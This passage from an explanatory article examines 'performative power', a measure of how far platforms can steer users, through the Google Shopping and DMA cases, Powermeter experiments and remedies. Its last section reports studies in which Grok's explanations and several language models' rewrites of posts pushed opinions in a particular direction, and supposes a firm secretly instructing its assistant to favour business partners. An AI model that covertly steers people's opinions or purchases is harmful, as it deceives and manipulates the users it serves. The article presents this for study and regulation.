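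The design addresses one weakness of Powermeter by keeping each person in the same group for two weeks, which gave people some time to adapt. Agarwal and Sen checked whether people began to search more or less, and found no difference. But two weeks is short, and some people may have developed habits around the summaries before the study began.

The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service, whenever they searched. Those who stuck with it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory because the people who stayed may differ from those who left. A drastic change might reveal more of P, but it is also more likely to drive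 away the people the investigator needs to observe.

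## Whether competition law and AI governance can use it

The argument for using performative power in competition law is that digital platforms have power because they can steer people, that an investigator can measure this steering without defining a market, and that the measurement helps an authority decide a case. The experiments support the claim about measurement, within limits. Whether the measurement helps decide a case depends on what the law requires the authority to prove.

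### The Google Shopping case

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took their example from an EU case about price-comparison services for online shopping. A change to Google's search algorithm moved rival services down the general results, often by several places. Google also showed its own service in eye-catching boxes that rivals could not use. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance as a search engine by favouring its own service, a practice known as self-preferencing. The General Court dismissed Google's challenge, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that ruling in 2024.

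The dispute was partly about how much the layout had shifted traffic. The Commission relied on its own analysis of how position and display affect clicks, and Google argued on appeal that the analysis contained methodological errors. A randomised experiment would answer some such objections, because it assigns layouts to users at random. But it can't be run retroactively, and the Powermeter data date from 2023 and 2024, years after the conduct that the Commission penalised.

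A lost click on a results page is also not the same as a lost share of a rival's business, since people reach the rival by other routes too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore multiply the share of clicks lost by the share of the rival's traffic that is exposed to the loss:

**0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30**

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rival's referrals that come from Google | 0.8 | Assumed, but close to a figure in the Commission's decision |
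| Share of those that arrive while the rival ranks in the top two | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Allowance for a smaller effect in second place | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Share of clicks that the first result loses | 0.66 | Measured, on searches with a shopping box |

Of every 100 visits to the rival, 80 come from Google, 56 of them while the site holds one of the top two places. Google could divert about 53% of those 56, or 30 visits. The researchers apply the allowance for second place to both places, which makes this part of the estimate cautious.

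The 66% loss comes from adding both ads and a shopping box, and the ads were not part of the conduct. The loss from a box and a one-place demotion was 53%, which lowers the result to about 24%. But Google often demoted rivals by more than one place, and the researchers report no estimate for a box combined with a larger demotion.

The result depends as much on the assumed inputs as on the measured one. If only 35% of the referrals from Google arrived while the rival was in the top two, the 24% would fall to 12%. The assumed share of traffic that comes from Google has better support, because the researchers cite a finding that up to 82% of traffic to comparison services came through Google. "Up to" implies that some services depended on Google less. The researchers also date the figure to 2022 but attribute it to the 2017 decision, so an authority would have to check which year it describes.

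The multiplication also assumes that people who miss the rival on Google don't reach its site some other way. If a shopper remembers the site's name and types in the address, the rival loses nothing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat the result as a conservative lower bound on performative power, but it is a lower bound only if the assumed inputs are no higher than the true ones.

### Power, harm and merit

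Hardt and colleagues warn that power is distinct from harm, and that inferring harm from power takes further argument. In an ordinary market, a higher price helps the seller and hurts every buyer, so power over price is closely tied to harm. Steering, by contrast, can help or hurt users. A search engine that demotes fraudulent shops may move as many clicks as one that demotes honest rivals, and P would be the same in both cases.

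An investigator can define performative power, P, in a way that partly ties it to harm. Hardt and colleagues suggest recording the features of people's lives that the firm affects, choosing a distance that reflects how much each change burdens them, and restricting the action set to things the firm actually does. They use this approach in their model of people adapting to a threshold, where the burden of every change is known. In Google Shopping, an authority would have to work out how much worse off a shopper is after clicking on Google's box instead of a rival's link. Click data can't establish that without evidence on prices, choice or quality.

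Another objection is that people may click on the first result because Google usually puts a good one there. The experiment partly answers this, because the same result lost clicks when it moved down, which its relevance can't explain. But the loss partly reflects people's trust in the top slot, which Google may have earned by ranking well. A better search engine could therefore have more performative power. That is reasonable for a measure of what a firm can do, since a firm can misuse trust however it gained it. However, it means a high P is not evidence of wrongdoing. EU law similarly allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position.

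### Dominance and the choice of population

To prove an abuse, the Commission must first show that the firm is dominant, meaning that it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Showing dominance normally requires defining a market. High performative power is not enough, because even a village newspaper can have it without being dominant. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concede that how their approach would fit into existing legal frameworks is an open question.

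The Bing results illustrate the difficulty. Demotion had a larger apparent effect on Bing, which accounted for only 1.1% of the recorded clicks. Taken at face value, this would mean that the much smaller search engine has more power. The researchers suspect that the effect is larger because Bing places more ads and specialised results among the ordinary ones, so a demoted result ends up farther down the page.

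The ranking reverses if the population is all the participants' recorded searches, on either engine, and the outcome is still the probability of a click on the original first result. Even if a new layout on Bing cut that probability from 1 to 0 on every Bing search, the average change over the whole population would be only 0.011. On Google, just moving the first result down one place gives an average change of 0.19 × 0.989, or about 0.19. Google's lower bound is therefore about 17 times Bing's upper limit.

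This is a sensible repair, but it requires treating searches on Google and Bing as one population, which is much like deciding that they compete in one market. Adding questions that people ask AI assistants would lower both figures. The Google Shopping calculation also accounts for a firm's reach, through the share of referrals. That share would be small for Bing, because few of a rival's visitors arrive from there.

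### Clicks and lasting dependence

Powermeter did not test how firmly people were attached to their search engine. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) studied this in a field experiment with American desktop users, reported in the US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. When they required Google users to actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But about a third of the users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. When the researchers switched people's default to Bing, many did not switch back.

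Google's position therefore seems to rest partly on users' inattention and their untested beliefs about rivals. Rearranging a results page wouldn't reveal either. An investigator interested in dependence could include changes to the default search engine in the action set and record which engine people use months later, but that is a different and slower experiment.

A large effect on clicks can also come with little change in competition. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how very large platforms, called gatekeepers, run their main services, has bound Google since March 2024. To comply, Google removed links to Google Maps from its European results pages. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Louis Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, 2024) found that people responded by searching for Google Maps more often, with no clear gain for rival map services. The removal was incomplete because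 Google kept buttons for directions and addresses that open its maps, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Even so, an analyst who counted only clicks on the missing link would have greatly overstated how much rivals stood to gain.

### Screening for problems

Hardt and colleagues propose performative power only as a tool to flag situations that merit further investigation, because it indicates a potential for harm to users. An authority might repeat the same swap of results on the same search engine every year and investigate any sharp increase in the effect. It could also compare two services' effects on the same population, as in the Bing example.

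Testing one action gives only a lower bound on a platform's performative power, so a small effect isn't enough for an authority to clear a firm during screening. The authority would have to test several actions and explain why it chose them.

### Proving the effect of a conduct

Once an authority suspects a particular conduct, it knows which action to test. In Google Shopping, for example, a measured loss of clicks would have been relevant evidence. The Digital Markets Act leaves less room for such evidence. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under the act for self-preferencing in search, part of a total announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The search decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places,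 translation, sports results and games.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users. According to PPC Land, the Commission answered that the act applies regardless of the effects on competition, and that it had no duty to investigate those effects when judging how serious the breach was. It also rejected the argument that a rival's service is similar only if users see it as a substitute, and instead compared what the services do. Lawmakers had deliberately kept market-definition concepts out of the act. Performative power's main attraction is that it avoids those concepts, so it offers little extra help here.

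Effects matter more when a rival sues for compensation, since it has to show what it lost. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that Google's competitors were preparing claims within days of the fine. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court had ruled for Klarna Technologies in a damages case over comparison shopping. Suppose a rival has 76,000 visits a month and can show that self-preferencing took away 24% of its traffic. It would otherwise have had 100,000 visits, so multiplying the missing 24,000 by the average profit per visit gives a first estimate of its monthly loss. The platform could challenge every assumption behind the 24% in court.

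Neither the Commission's announcement nor PPC Land's account of the decision indicates that the Commission used performative power. Gabriele Carovano, one of the Powermeter researchers, works at the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper includes a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the authority's.

### Checking a remedy

The Digital Markets Act gives more scope for measurement after a finding of breach, because a gatekeeper must show that its compliance measures are effective. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. Industry groups wrote on the day of the decision, in *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), that the central question of how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved.

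Google introduced a new search layout in Europe on 8 September. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one specialised search engine at the top of the page, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants. Google has removed features such as real-time prices from the carousel. A Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history, and the company argued that it helped online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. Stanciuc points out that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

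An independent experiment could test parts of both sides' cases. A browser extension could hide the rival search engines for randomly chosen searches, or move them below the carousel, and record whether clicks go to rivals, to the hotels themselves or to Google's own services. Researchers could also ask users how satisfied they were, as Agarwal and Sen did in their experiment on AI summaries. Powermeter could only hide and reorder what was already on the page, so restoring the old layout with live prices would require Google's cooperation or a more elaborate tool.

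A ban on self-preferencing removes some actions from the set F, so another check is to calculate P over the remaining actions, which would measure how much steering the ban still allows. That amount could be large, because Google's algorithm still decides the order in the new layout. A fall in P would not by itself prove that the remedy had worked, because the law requires equal treatment and a firm can treat its rivals unequally even when the effect is small.

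By early December 2026 the dispute had widened beyond the layout to include a separate order for Google to share its data, which Google had appealed (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The July decision also left out Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission said it would continue to discuss how the decision's principles apply to them. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules of conduct. In January 2026 it proposed one on fair ranking. Experiments with rankings could also help check compliance with such a rule.

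### Applying the measure to AI assistants

An AI assistant often gives a single answer instead of a list of links. The firm that runs it can steer people by changing what the assistant recommends, how it describes the alternatives and what it leaves out. Applying performative power to assistants is still a proposal, but the definition applies to them with little difficulty.

For shopping advice, the participants could be people who ask the assistant what to buy. The actions would be the different instructions the firm could give its model, and the outcome would be each person's probability of buying from one of the firm's business partners. For political questions, the outcome could be a person's position on an issue, scored from 0 to 1. The firm could assign instructions at random and compare the groups. An outsider would find this experiment harder to run than one that rearranges search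 results, because a browser extension would have to rewrite the assistant's answers.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, provide evidence that such instructions matter. They audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to give context for other people's posts. Following X's published implementation, they asked Grok to explain human-written posts about abortion. Its explanations supported the author's stance more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline X had given the model.

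They also had nine language models improve people's posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning. The models still tended to push the posts in a particular direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Adding an ideological viewpoint to the instructions moved the bias in the expected direction, so a platform could choose which way to push posts.

These tests measured text, so they do not give a value for P. Readers might ignore Grok's explanation or react against it. To estimate P, an investigator would have to show people explanations written with and without the guideline and record what they thought or did afterwards.

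Such an experiment could still miss much of the effect, because people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their original view a weight of 20%. The AI moves every opinion it passes on a tenth of the way towards 1. An opinion of 0.5 then reaches other people as 0.55, and after one round everyone holds

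**0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54**

In the next round, the AI shifts opinions again, starting from 0.54. Opinions settle at about 0.64, so the final shift of 0.14 is more than three times the first-round shift of 0.04. An experiment that exposed a few isolated people to the AI would measure roughly the first-round shift. Powermeter's assumption that one search does not affect another was reasonable for web results, but the equivalent assumption is much weaker for opinions. The researchers derived this amplification from a model and did not observe it among X's users.

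Firms can also steer people through what they disclose. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give the example of an airline that shows one price on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. Suppose 100 people would buy a ticket at €100, and each euro off the advertised price brings in one more buyer. An airline that charges what it advertises can earn at most €10,000. If it advertises €80 but charges €110, the advertised price attracts 120 people, who pay a total of €13,200 provided nobody backs out at the last step.

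The researchers cite performative power as the ability such a firm exercises, but they do not use the measure in their mathematics. The definition can include disclosure if the investigator counts the firm's public statements among its actions. For example, in one action, a firm might tell users that its assistant recommends products on quality alone while instructing the model to favour partners. An investigator who varied only the model's instructions would miss the part of the effect that comes from the statement.

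The same gap between what a firm discloses and what it uses could undermine an audit. Tsirtsis and colleagues relied on the implementation that X had released, so their findings describe the live feature only if X was using the same one. An authority with legal powers could demand the instructions in use. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues go further and propose regulating the deployment of predictive models much as consumer law regulates advertising, holding institutions accountable for deception. After reviewing EU law, Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that existing legislation may be inadequate for AI that shapes opinion on a large scale.
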